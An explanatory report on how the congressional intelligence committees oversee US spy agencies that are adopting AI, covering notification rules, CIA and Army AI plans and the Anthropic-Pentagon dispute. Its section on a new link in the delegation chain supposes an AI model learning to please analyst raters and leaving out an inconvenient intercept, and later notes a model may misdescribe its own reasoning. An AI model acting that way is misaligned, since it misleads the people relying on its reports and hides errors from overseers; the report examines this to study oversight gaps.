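# Congressional Intelligence Committees and the Oversight of AI-Staffed Spy Agencies

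## How Congress oversees the intelligence agencies

Two committees of Congress, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, oversee the United States' 18 intelligence agencies. These include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits foreign sources and runs secret operations; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and smaller offices inside departments such as Energy and the Treasury. A Director of National Intelligence coordinates the agencies.

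The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide from Congress's in-house research arm, the Congressional Research Service, describes oversight as making sure, after a law has passed, that it works as intended and that officials administer it efficiently. Most committees get a lot of help with this from reporters, lobbyists, think tanks and citizens with complaints. The intelligence committees get little, because outsiders cannot see what the agencies do. In *At a Crossroads, Part II*, Tommy Ross (2018), who spent years as a senior congressional aide, calls the two committees the "last line of defense". The only other oversight comes from a few inspectors general, who are watchdogs inside the executive branch, and from occasional reviews by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

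### Why Congress created the committees

For almost thirty years after the CIA's founding in 1947, Congress had no intelligence committees. Subcommittees of the Armed Services Committees nominally oversaw the agency, but legislators mostly trusted it to regulate itself. Critics called this attitude "benign neglect", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*.

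Congress tightened its oversight of the intelligence agencies after journalists revealed in the 1970s that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War and had meddled in Chile's elections. It first used its control of spending. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 barred spending on covert action (activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government means to hide its own role) unless the president issued a finding, a formal authorization explaining why the operation mattered to national security. In 1975 each chamber set up a temporary committee of inquiry, the Senate's under Frank Church and the House's under Otis Pike. Their hearings exposed illegal and unethical conduct across the agencies. Church concluded that a basic reason for this conduct was the agencies' immunity from congressional oversight, which put part of the blame on Congress. The Senate made its committee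 permanent in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

The new committees have always shared jurisdiction over intelligence with the Armed Services, Appropriations, Judiciary, Homeland Security and foreign affairs committees, each of which oversees part of it. Some observers think this dilutes the two committees' authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that others consider it a strength, because more legislators then know something about activities that hardly anyone else can see.

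### The duty to inform, and what the committees can do

The committees depend on the agencies for information. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter ordered agency heads to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant activities they anticipated. A later president could have revoked that order, so Congress wrote the duty into the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 1981. The act also requires agencies to provide information the committees request and to report illegal activities and significant failures.

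The committees cannot veto a covert action, because the law does not require their approval to start one. A president who has signed a finding and notified Congress may go ahead even if every member objects. In some cases, the president may notify only eight congressional leaders instead of the full committees. Members who object can argue in private or try to pass a restriction in the next bill, but passing a bill takes months, and an operation may be over in days.

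The annual authorization bill is the intelligence committees' most powerful tool. *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025), which covers the Senate committee's activities in 2023 and 2024, calls these bills the committee's "primary means" of oversight. The cycle starts with the president's budget request. Each committee holds classified budget hearings and writes its own bill. The two then negotiate a common text, which Congress usually passes as part of the much larger defense authorization act. The bill for fiscal 2025 left the Senate committee in June 2024 and became law on December 23.

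The public sees only part of the annual intelligence authorization. For fiscal 2027 the administration disclosed a single figure, a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) leaves the breakdown to a classified annex. The annex's schedule of amounts has the force of law. The rest of the annex is not technically law, but according to Ross the agencies treat it as though it were. The committee's rules allow any senator to read the annex, but Ross writes that the vast majority of members of Congress never do. An authorization only approves programs and sets their rules, and the money comes through separate appropriations committees.

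Hearings are mostly secret too. The main exception is the yearly "Worldwide Threats" hearing, at which the agency chiefs testify in public before moving to a closed session. The Senate committee has held one every year since 1994 except 1999 and 2020. The committee meets more often in closed session, and in 2023 and 2024 it held at least 16 formal hearings and briefings on Russia alone.

Between hearings, members and their staff write letters and ask for documents. If an agency refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce records. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas alone, while most Senate committees need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a client briefing on the 2026 elections by the law firm Jenner & Block. Each committee can rewrite these rules when a new Congress begins.

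Only the Senate can confirm or reject the president's nominees. Since a 2004 change in Senate rules, civilian nominees for intelligence posts go through its intelligence committee. Disputes over appointments can affect the agencies' powers. In June 2026, a standoff over the president's choice of an acting intelligence chief led to the expiry of a spy authority that CBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says he hopes Senate can confirm Trump's DNI pick* (2026) calls key. But opposition from the minority party may not stop a nominee. In July, the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, said he would vote against Jay Clayton, the nominee for Director of National Intelligence. ABC News' *Sen. Warner says he won't vote to confirm Jay Clayton as DNI* (2026) reported that Warner expected Clayton to win anyway because Republicans held the Senate, and Clayton now has the job.

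### Who leads the committees after the 2026 elections

Two Arkansas Republicans, Tom Cotton in the Senate and Rick Crawford in the House, chair the intelligence committees until the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Both won re-election on November 3 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Sanders Declares Arkansas Congressional Election Results*), but their party lost both chambers. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, will take over the House committee. Warner, who chaired the Senate committee until January 2025, will probably do so again (Scott, 2026, *Two Va. senators poised to lead committees after long wait*). The House committee also lost three members at the polls (Bullis, 2026, *House intelligence and national security hawks suffer major losses*).

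The change matters because a committee uses its powers only when its majority wants to. A Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, describes little congressional scrutiny of the state of the agencies during the first two years of President Trump's second term. In that time the administration forced out hundreds of officers, and the Director of National Intelligence cut that office's staff by about 40%. Himes promises investigations, starting with what Himes calls retaliatory firings and with whether analysts now avoid subjects that might anger the White House. The duty to keep the committees informed stayed the same between 2025 and 2027, but the people entitled to insist on it changed.

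### What good oversight would look like

"Good" is slippery here, since a member who trusts the agencies and a member who fears them want different things from a hearing. The most useful definition comes from the political scientist Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, who interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff. They broadly agreed on four tasks, and the Senate committee's recent work supplies an example of each:

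- Making sure that intelligence policies and activities stay within the law. The committee reviews how agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.
- Setting strategy and funding, so that money follows priorities. This is the business of the authorization bill and its secret schedule.
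- Examining and improving existing programs and practices. The fiscal 2024 act, for instance, laid down new requirements for reporting and investigating sexual assault within the CIA.
- Informing the public about what secret agencies are for. The threats hearing does some of this, as do the activity reports that the committee has published every two years since 1977.

These four tasks are a fair standard for judging oversight because they came from both legislators and their staff, who stressed the law, and intelligence officials, who stressed winning public support. Nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

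Zegart also tried to measure oversight. Among fifteen House and Senate committees, in five sample years between 1985 and 2005, the intelligence committees held the fewest hearings in every year but one. In 2005 the House committee held 23, including secret ones, while Foreign Affairs held 104. Over the same two decades, the Senate committee considered an average of six bills a year, while the Commerce Committee considered 241. The comparison of bills is weaker evidence than it seems, since one authorization act with a thick classified annex can contain most of a year's decisions. The difference in hearings is harder to explain away. But Zegart points out that no data set includes a staffer's phone calls, or the plans that officials dropped for fear of having to defend them before a committee.

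The best-known judgment predates Zegart's. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It said the committees lacked "power, influence, and sustained capability", a phrase Ross quotes. The commission ranked fixing oversight among its most important and most difficult recommendations. In 2007 its vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, told the Senate intelligence committee that Congress was not doing its job and that the country was less safe as a result. Zegart writes that members of both parties nodded, but no major change followed.

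Church had found agencies breaking the law while Congress ignored it, whereas the Commission found that agencies shared information badly and set poor priorities, and that the committees were too weak to make them improve. The failure had moved from the first of the four tasks to the second and third. The Senate adopted several of the Commission's proposals in October 2004, including an end to the eight-year limit on committee service, and the Congressional Research Service reports a view that the committees have had more authority and done better work since. But Zegart, writing a decade after the attacks, still judged Congress the least reformed part of the intelligence system.

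### A chain of delegation, with a new link

Both complaints concern the same arrangement, which political scientists describe as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate governing to members of Congress. Congress creates and funds the intelligence agencies and delegates intelligence work to their heads, who delegate it to their officers. At every link, the people who delegate the work know less about it than the people who do it, and cannot be sure that those people want the same outcome. Voters use elections to manage the first link, and Congress uses hearings, budgets, subpoenas and confirmations to manage the second. Supervisors, agency lawyers and inspectors general manage the third.

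Secrecy badly weakens voters' ability to hold Congress accountable for overseeing intelligence, because they can hardly punish a legislator for neglecting something they cannot see. Congress's control over the agencies is complicated because agency heads also answer to the president, who chooses them and can fire them. Members of Congress therefore disagree about whom they are supposed to be watching. The Congressional Research Service describes one school that wants the committees to help the agencies perform, another that wants a counterweight to the president, and a third that distrusts the agencies themselves.

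Officers have now begun to delegate to AI systems, which adds a link at the bottom of the chain of delegation. In an AI-staffed agency, AI systems would do much of the analysis or operational work themselves, rather than only serving as tools for the people who do it. AI agents make this possible. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, acting as it goes, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An officer might ask an agent to find out who finances a smuggling ring, and it would search databases, write and run code, follow up names and draft a report, perhaps without anyone reading the hundreds of steps in between. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would direct the Director of National Intelligence to issue guidance on the use of such systems.

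An AI agent can go wrong by making a mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, or by following a dishonest official's instructions. It can also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims that neither its developers nor its users intended. This can happen because developers do not write a system's aims into it directly. They train it by rewarding outputs that score well, and the system may learn to pursue the score instead of the purpose behind it. For example, developers who want accurate intelligence assessments might reward a system when experienced analysts rate its drafts highly. The system may learn to please the analysts instead, and because analysts tend to like clean conclusions, it may leave out an intercept that would undermine one.

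The committees are familiar with error and abuse, having spent fifty years asking officials what they knew and what they ordered. Those questions might not uncover misalignment in an AI system. If the system omitted an intercept, the officer who assigned the task and the agency head who testifies about it may both have acted in good faith. They could tell the committees everything they know and satisfy the duty to inform without revealing the omission, because neither knows about it.

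## How much intelligence work AI does now

American intelligence agencies use AI to sort and translate what they collect, and they have begun to use it for drafting. Their leaders have announced plans that go much further, but no public source shows AI running an intelligence agency today. Most of the evidence comes from speeches by officials, who like their agencies to sound modern, so this section separates the tools officers already have from the ones their leaders promise.

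*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as policymakers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. The main question for the committees is how much officers still know after they pass some of that work on to AI systems. The table sorts current and planned uses by how much of the work the AI does.

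| What AI does | Example | Status in late 2026 | Who used to know what was done, and may no longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists | Sorting and translating intercepts | In use and expanding | The linguist or junior analyst who went through the raw material |
| Drafts | The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" | Planned for all the CIA's analytic platforms by about 2028 | The analyst who wrote the judgment |
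| Produces alone | The CIA's first AI-generated report | One known case; accounts of the human role differ | The supervisor who could question the author |
| Acts alone | The Army's planned hacking agents | Early development | The operator at the keyboard |

### Sorting and translating

The CIA was using AI to triage, translate and transcribe material by 2024, most visibly in a platform called OSIRIS, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). The NSA has even more to sort because it takes in vast amounts of data every day, from intercepted conversations to signals from radars and weapons.

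In September 2026 David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that AI could help analysts find useful information faster. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports his prediction that analysts will soon use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information much more quickly than current methods, which can take days or weeks. Much of this was about future use, as the agency was "looking at how to use" AI for triage. But the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, says in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that the agency has used AI of some kind for decades. Older kinds of AI are certainly in use, but it is unclear how much the agency uses the newest models.

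Kosiba also promised that a human will always "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the agency complies with the law, ExecutiveGov reported. That check doesn't cover the material the models filter out. Suppose a model goes through 9,000 phone calls from a foreign port and passes 40 to an analyst. The analyst can check all 40 and still not know what was in the other 8,960. A linguist who had worked through some of those calls could have told a supervisor or a congressional investigator what the agency was ignoring.

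It is hard to say how much knowledge is lost this way. Imbordino said volume has always been a problem, which suggests nobody listened to many calls before AI either. A good model might bring more of the important calls to someone's attention.

### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public statement of the agency's AI plans in a speech on April 9, 2026, hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The number is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Politico's story on the speech, which Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), describes the CIA as "testing" 300 projects, and a tested project may never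 reach working officers.

Ellis said that within a couple of years, all of the CIA's analytic platforms will include AI coworkers, which are classified versions of the generative AI that the public uses. They will help analysts draft key judgments (an assessment's main conclusions), edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards for sound analysis and spot trends in incoming information. Government Executive (2026) reported that humans would stay "looped into the process", and Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

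But drafting a key judgment is close to thinking. An analyst who writes that a government will probably not invade its neighbor this year has had to choose the word "probably" and knows which reports pointed the other way, while one who approves the same sentence from an AI coworker may agree with it without having read those reports. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* reports that speakers at the summit where Ellis spoke had a related worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident output. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, wanted analysts to be free to experiment with AI as long as a human reviewed its unrefined output before it reached policymakers.

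The AI tools that government employees have now can be much more modest than their leaders' plans. For *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) spoke to officials who use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. One refuses to look at any product that staff have not run through AI. Another could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox, and said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home matched four hours on government systems. Neither was describing a spy agency's classified tools, but their experience is a reason to be careful about treating a leader's plans as a description of how staff work now.

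### The first AI-generated report

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history. This is the nearest thing in public to AI producing intelligence alone, and the accounts of it disagree:

- Defense One wrote that the agency used AI "to generate" the report, which leaves the human role open.
- Politico called it the CIA's first "autonomous" intelligence report. In The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, a summary of Politico's story, this became "fully autonomous".
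- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went furthest in its headline, but its last paragraph hedged that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement.
- SCSP, which hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted".

All of these accounts go back to one remark in one speech. "AI-assisted" could describe a report that a person planned, corrected and signed, while "without human involvement" rules that out. Ellis's promise that humans would make the key decisions was about the agency's future use of AI, so it does not show who did what on this report. The accounts do not include the report's subject, its readers, or whether an officer reviewed it before it went out.

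*The Silent Revolution* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026), a blog post by an attendee, adds that the report was a milestone for the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs spies. The post is overexcited and no other account has this detail, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the report may have relayed what a source said, which is simpler than assessing what a foreign government will do.

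The supervisor loses the most when AI produces a report alone. A supervisor who doubts a human analyst's report can ask why it leaves out a certain source, and the analyst can remember. The supervisor can also ask an AI system, but its answer may not accurately describe how it reached the conclusion. Either committee could learn a good deal about this one report by asking the CIA for the text and the names of anyone who reviewed it.

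### Agents that act

Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents. Ellis does not specify which missions the agents would take on.

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in October 2026, gives details from documents about a program called ECHOTRIBBLE. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's hacking and network defense, wants AI agents that can find their own way through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets there. The program is at an early stage, and one of the documents is a description that the command circulated to potential contractors. The documents do not show that any agent has attacked anything.

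Army Cyber Command is a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence agencies, but soldiers of a military intelligence brigade do much of its hacking. These soldiers would know less about an operation if they sent an AI agent instead of breaking into the network by hand. They would know what they asked for and what the agent reported back, but not necessarily which machines it entered or what it found on the way to the target.

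### Ratcliffe's case for "smart risks"

The CIA has reorganized to adopt AI faster. Its director, John Ratcliffe (2026), described the changes on June 30 in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. The Directorate of Digital Innovation has become the Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and no longer handles offensive hacking or open-source intelligence. The agency has elevated the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which oversees its clandestine hacking, to a mission center. A "data sprint" will standardize the format of the agency's records and make them easier to search.

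Ratcliffe also wants to buy technology faster. Acquiring a new system for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, and a security assessment added at least nine more, by which time, Ratcliffe said, the technology was out of date. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and it made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe did not say how much of the old security assessment the CIA has kept.

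The argument for all this is that adversaries are adopting the same technology and that there is no risk-free way to use it. Ratcliffe therefore wants the CIA to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a proposal by former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they know it. Ratcliffe compared the newest models' capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", and also insisted that only people can decide which path to follow.

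Waiting does have drawbacks, and Ratcliffe's approach is sensible for many tools. If a translation program garbles Farsi, a linguist will notice within days and the agency can fix it. But the agency can only correct mistakes that somebody notices, and an intercept missing from an assessment is much harder to spot than garbled Farsi.

Ratcliffe has delegated authority over acquisitions to the "lowest possible level", so that the people closest to a problem make the decision. This speeds up buying and probably gets officers better tools, but the senior officials who testify to Congress may know less about which AI systems their agency has bought.

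### Dependence on a few suppliers

The agencies rely on private companies for the most capable models, and a dispute in 2026 showed how suddenly that supply can change. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk.

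The military said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Restraining domestic spying is part of the committees' job, but here a company was using a contract to do it.

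Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results so far are split:

- In California, a judge blocked the government's wider ban on Claude in March. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's designation of the company was unlawful. Lin did not believe that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, since it had kept pursuing work with Anthropic.
- In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's other designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain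 risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of Defense Department work. The department includes the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not the CIA. After the first round of rulings, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could still work with agencies outside the department. Ellis said in April that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it, and that it would spread its work across several vendors.

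By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, Vincent reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. Switching is slow because technicians have to remove each integration piece by piece, and a replacement must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. According to Scientific American, each model also fails in its own ways, so what users have learned about one model's mistakes may not help them with the next.

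Two sources told Axios that in April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the agency's parent department called the company a risk (*Scoop*, 2026). *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that on June 12 the government directed Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals. Anthropic pulled back the models' release, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result.

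The NSA may have kept earlier versions of Mythos, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). In August, Antipov claimed in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (2026), a story on a Russian security news site, that the NSA was still secretly testing Mythos. That is weak evidence, and it is not publicly known whether the agency uses the model now.

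Senator Warner said in June that the NSA's director had described Mythos breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorized test of the security of internal networks. Both accounts could be true, since a model can break into nearly everything during an authorized test. But the public had no way to tell how serious the result was, even after a senior overseer had described it.

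The NSA wants access to models from many companies, and a June executive order calls for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Having more suppliers would make an agency less vulnerable to a dispute with any one of them, but it would also give the committees more systems to understand. The companies would hold much of the knowledge about how they trained each model and what they changed between versions, and the agencies' duty to inform the committees does not extend to them.

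## What agencies must report to the committees

Two sections of Title 50 of the US Code, the part of federal law on national security, set out what the agencies must report to the committees. Section 3091, *General congressional oversight provisions*, makes the president responsible for keeping both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The president must also promptly report illegal activities and any steps to correct them.

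Section 3092, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, gives the heads of agencies two duties:

- They must report significant anticipated activities and significant failures in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why they matter.
- They must hand over any material about intelligence activities that either committee requests for its work, if it is in their custody or control.

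Agencies must report work that others do on their behalf, so they can't avoid this duty by hiring a contractor. Their duty to hand over material is narrower and may not cover records that only the contractor holds. Covert actions follow separate rules.

Agency heads must report all this only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. An agency could read that phrase as permission to withhold information, though under section 3091 nothing in the law lets it do so on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The most natural reading of the two provisions together is that agencies may be careful about how they inform the committees but may not treat them as unauthorized recipients.

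Neither section defines "significant". Section 3092 leaves the standards to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 112.

### From an event to a notice

The current version of the directive, ODNI's *Congressional Notification*, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

1. Something happens, such as the failure of a satellite, and someone in the agency notices.
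2. The news reaches a senior official whose job is to help the agency head identify matters to report.
3. The agency head, or a deputy acting for the head, decides whether the event is significant enough to report.
4. Within 14 days of that decision, the agency sends the committees a written notice. If it can't finish the notice in time, it may tell them orally first and follow up in writing.
5. The agency sends a copy to ODNI.

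The agency notifies the committees by letter. According to an internal NSA newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, either the agency's director or its head of legislative affairs signs the letter, and the House and Senate appropriations committees also receive it. If the matter might lead to a criminal case, the agency must consult the Justice Department before telling the committees.

The 14 days start when the agency decides that an event is reportable, not when the event happens or when somebody discovers it. The directive calls for "timely identification" of reportable events but sets no deadline for making the decision.

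The committees could not read a letter about everything 18 agencies do, so someone has to choose what to report, and each agency knows the facts of its own work best. The directive also favors disclosure, with a presumption in favor of written notice and an instruction to notify when in doubt. But an agency has an obvious incentive to judge its own failures minor.

The committees also can't easily check those judgments. ODNI gets copies of agencies' notices, but the directive does not require agencies to record what they decided not to report. A CIA notice for its analysts, *Reviewing and Reporting Significant DI Activities to Agency Management and Congress*, went further and had managers review activities "on the threshold" of reporting. If an agency keeps a list of activities that fell just short of being reported, either committee could request it under section 3092.

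### Has ODNI revised the directive?

The directive dates from November 2011, and ODNI revised it on June 29, 2017. The revision added a duty to report significant legal interpretations within 30 days of starting an activity that relies on one. It also added activities with foreign governments and likely effects on Americans' privacy to what agencies must report. The main provisions did not change. ODNI's *Congressional Notification* (2011) already had the 14-day rule, the same criteria for failures and the same reliance on the agency's judgment. An even earlier ODNI policy described significance as "a matter of judgment".

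The 2017 version is the latest in a list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists. That may change, since ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* carries a notice that all such policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction". Neither the 2011 nor the 2017 criteria mention AI.

### An invented example: a model that plays down one threat

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to draft reports on threats to American ships and bases. In January the supplier delivers a new version, which does better on the agency's tests, and the agency installs it. But the tests missed a flaw that lowers the system's estimates only for militias. Given the same evidence, the old version would have put the chance of a militia attack on a port at 30%, and the new one puts it at 22%.

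By summer the system has drafted 6,000 reports with this flaw. An analyst who reviews one sees a plausible number with plausible support and approves the report. But officials who read hundreds of them gradually worry less about militias and move patrol boats elsewhere.

The table tests this invented case against the directive's criteria, some of which it combines.

| What the directive lists as reportable | Would the agency report the update? |
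|---|---|
| Activities with a foreseeable, significant risk of exposure, compromise and loss of life | No. Nobody foresees these from a software update |
| Activities that the agency expects to have a major impact on foreign policy or national security | No. It expects slightly better reports |
| New collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones | No. The system analyzes information and does not collect it |
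| Significant purchases or budget changes of concern to Congress; transfers of equipment or services worth over $1 million to outsiders | No. The update comes under an existing contract |
| Extensive reorganization; significant activities at the direction of the president or National Security Council | No. Neither has happened |
| Large losses or significant leaks of classified information | No. Nothing has leaked |
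| A potentially pervasive failure of a collection system | No. The agency still collects everything it did before |
| A conclusion that a report contains major errors in analysis, with a significant impact on policy | Not yet. Nobody has reached that conclusion, and each error is small |
| Substantial changes in the capabilities or known vulnerabilities of intelligence systems | Perhaps, as an improvement. The flaw is not a known vulnerability |
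| Developments likely to concern Congress because of their substantial impact on national security | No. Nobody knows about the impact |
| Major cost overruns; major changes to a significant contract | No. The cost and contract are the same |
| Deaths in the performance of an intelligence activity | No. Sailors who died in a militia attack would not have been performing one |
| Illegal activity, serious crimes or significant misconduct | No. Everyone followed the rules |
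| Significant developments in a matter the agency has already reported | Only if it had reported the system before |
| Significant activities with foreign governments; significant effects on Americans' privacy or civil liberties | No. The reports concern militias abroad |

The closest match is "major errors in analysis", which an agency could interpret narrowly. Its lawyer might argue that good analysts often differ by eight percentage points, so no single report contains a major error.

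There is a good case that the directive covers the update anyway. Under the directive, a failure is significant if it is extensive, continuing or likely to seriously affect national security. Six thousand reports over six months are both extensive and continuing. The criteria are not exhaustive, and agencies should report doubtful cases.

The disagreement is over whether the agency judges the reports one at a time or together. Judging them together makes more sense for an AI system. When a hundred analysts each misjudge a threat slightly, some will overstate it and others understate it, so their errors partly cancel out, but a single model's errors can all be in the same direction. An agency that discovered the flaw should therefore report it as a significant failure.

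But the committees could still wait months for a notice. Suppose the agency installs the update on January 10, and an engineer notices something odd on April 2. The agency spends the spring measuring the problem, and on July 20 its head decides that the problem is significant. If the agency sends the notice by August 3, it has complied with the 14-day rule, even though nearly seven months have passed since the update. A committee could reasonably object that it was not "currently" informed after April. If the engineer had noticed nothing, the agency head would have made no decision and the committees would have received no notice. Later sections discuss whether agencies can know what their AI systems have done.

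The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would add reporting duties specific to AI, but most of them might not cover this update either. The committees would get a report every 180 days on novel uses of AI that agencies were considering for the next year. A use counts as novel if it is missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, breaks a restriction in that inventory or is "high-impact" under executive branch policy. A new version of a tool already in the inventory probably qualifies only if the use is high-impact.

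The bill would also create a process for tracking AI incidents, mainly security incidents, and would have ODNI consider policies for logging what AI agents do. Its definition of an agent excludes systems like this one, which only produce advice for a person to act on. The bill's most useful provision here may be its process for reviewing how each agency tests its AI, because a better test in January could have caught the flaw before the system drafted any reports.

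### Work under military authority

Most intelligence activities fall under Title 50 of the US Code, but the armed forces also conduct secret operations under Title 10, which covers the military. The title that applies affects who in Congress is told about an operation. The Defense Department reports its sensitive activities to four defense committees, the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). When these activities support a larger military operation, the Pentagon does not typically notify Congress in advance, whereas intelligence agencies generally must do so for significant activities.

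The boundary is especially blurry for what the military calls "operational preparation of the environment". This is groundwork for a possible mission, such as scouting a target up close, and it can include secret intelligence collection. The term comes from military doctrine, and no statute defines it. Congress has complained that the military overuses the label, which keeps operations away from the intelligence committees. The defense committees get quarterly briefings on some of this work, up to a total of $15 million. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the intelligence committees might not learn of the military's collection, and that the defense committees might not oversee it properly.

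Each chamber tries to close the gap between what its intelligence and defense committees know by reserving seats on the intelligence committee for members of the defense committees. Those members can combine what the committees know, but only if at least one committee has heard about the operation.

AI agents could make the boundary between intelligence collection and military operations harder to draw. One of the hacking agents the Army wants might spend days exploring an adversary's network, which looks like intelligence collection, and then disable part of it, which looks like an attack. If the Army treats the whole task as preparation for a military operation, the intelligence committees may not hear about either part.

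An analyst's workplace can matter as much as the analyst's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had asked a chatbot to go through the ship's manifest. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that the story relied on four anonymous sources. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific.

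If a CIA analyst had written that report, the agency would have struggled to argue that it contained no major error with a significant impact. But Special Operations Command Pacific is a military command, and Directive 112 covers only the 18 intelligence agencies and any others that the government designates. Section 3092 is broader. It binds the heads of all departments "involved in intelligence activities", so the Secretary of Defense arguably had to tell the intelligence committees anyway, though it is unclear whether anyone did.

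### The October 2026 letter

Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members (senior minority-party members) of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, brought up the ship again in a letter to President Trump dated October 28, 2026 (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). The letter mainly concerns the president's use of chatbots. According to press reports, Trump spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025, and asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation.

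Raskin and Garcia used two military cases to argue that AI advice can be dangerous. One was the ship, and the other was a strike that killed at least 123 children at an Iranian school, which press reports blamed partly on overreliance on AI. They asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, lists what they wanted it to cover:

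- policies for keeping records of what officials typed into chatbots and what came back
- contracts with the companies that supply the systems
- cybersecurity safeguards and controls on who can see the data
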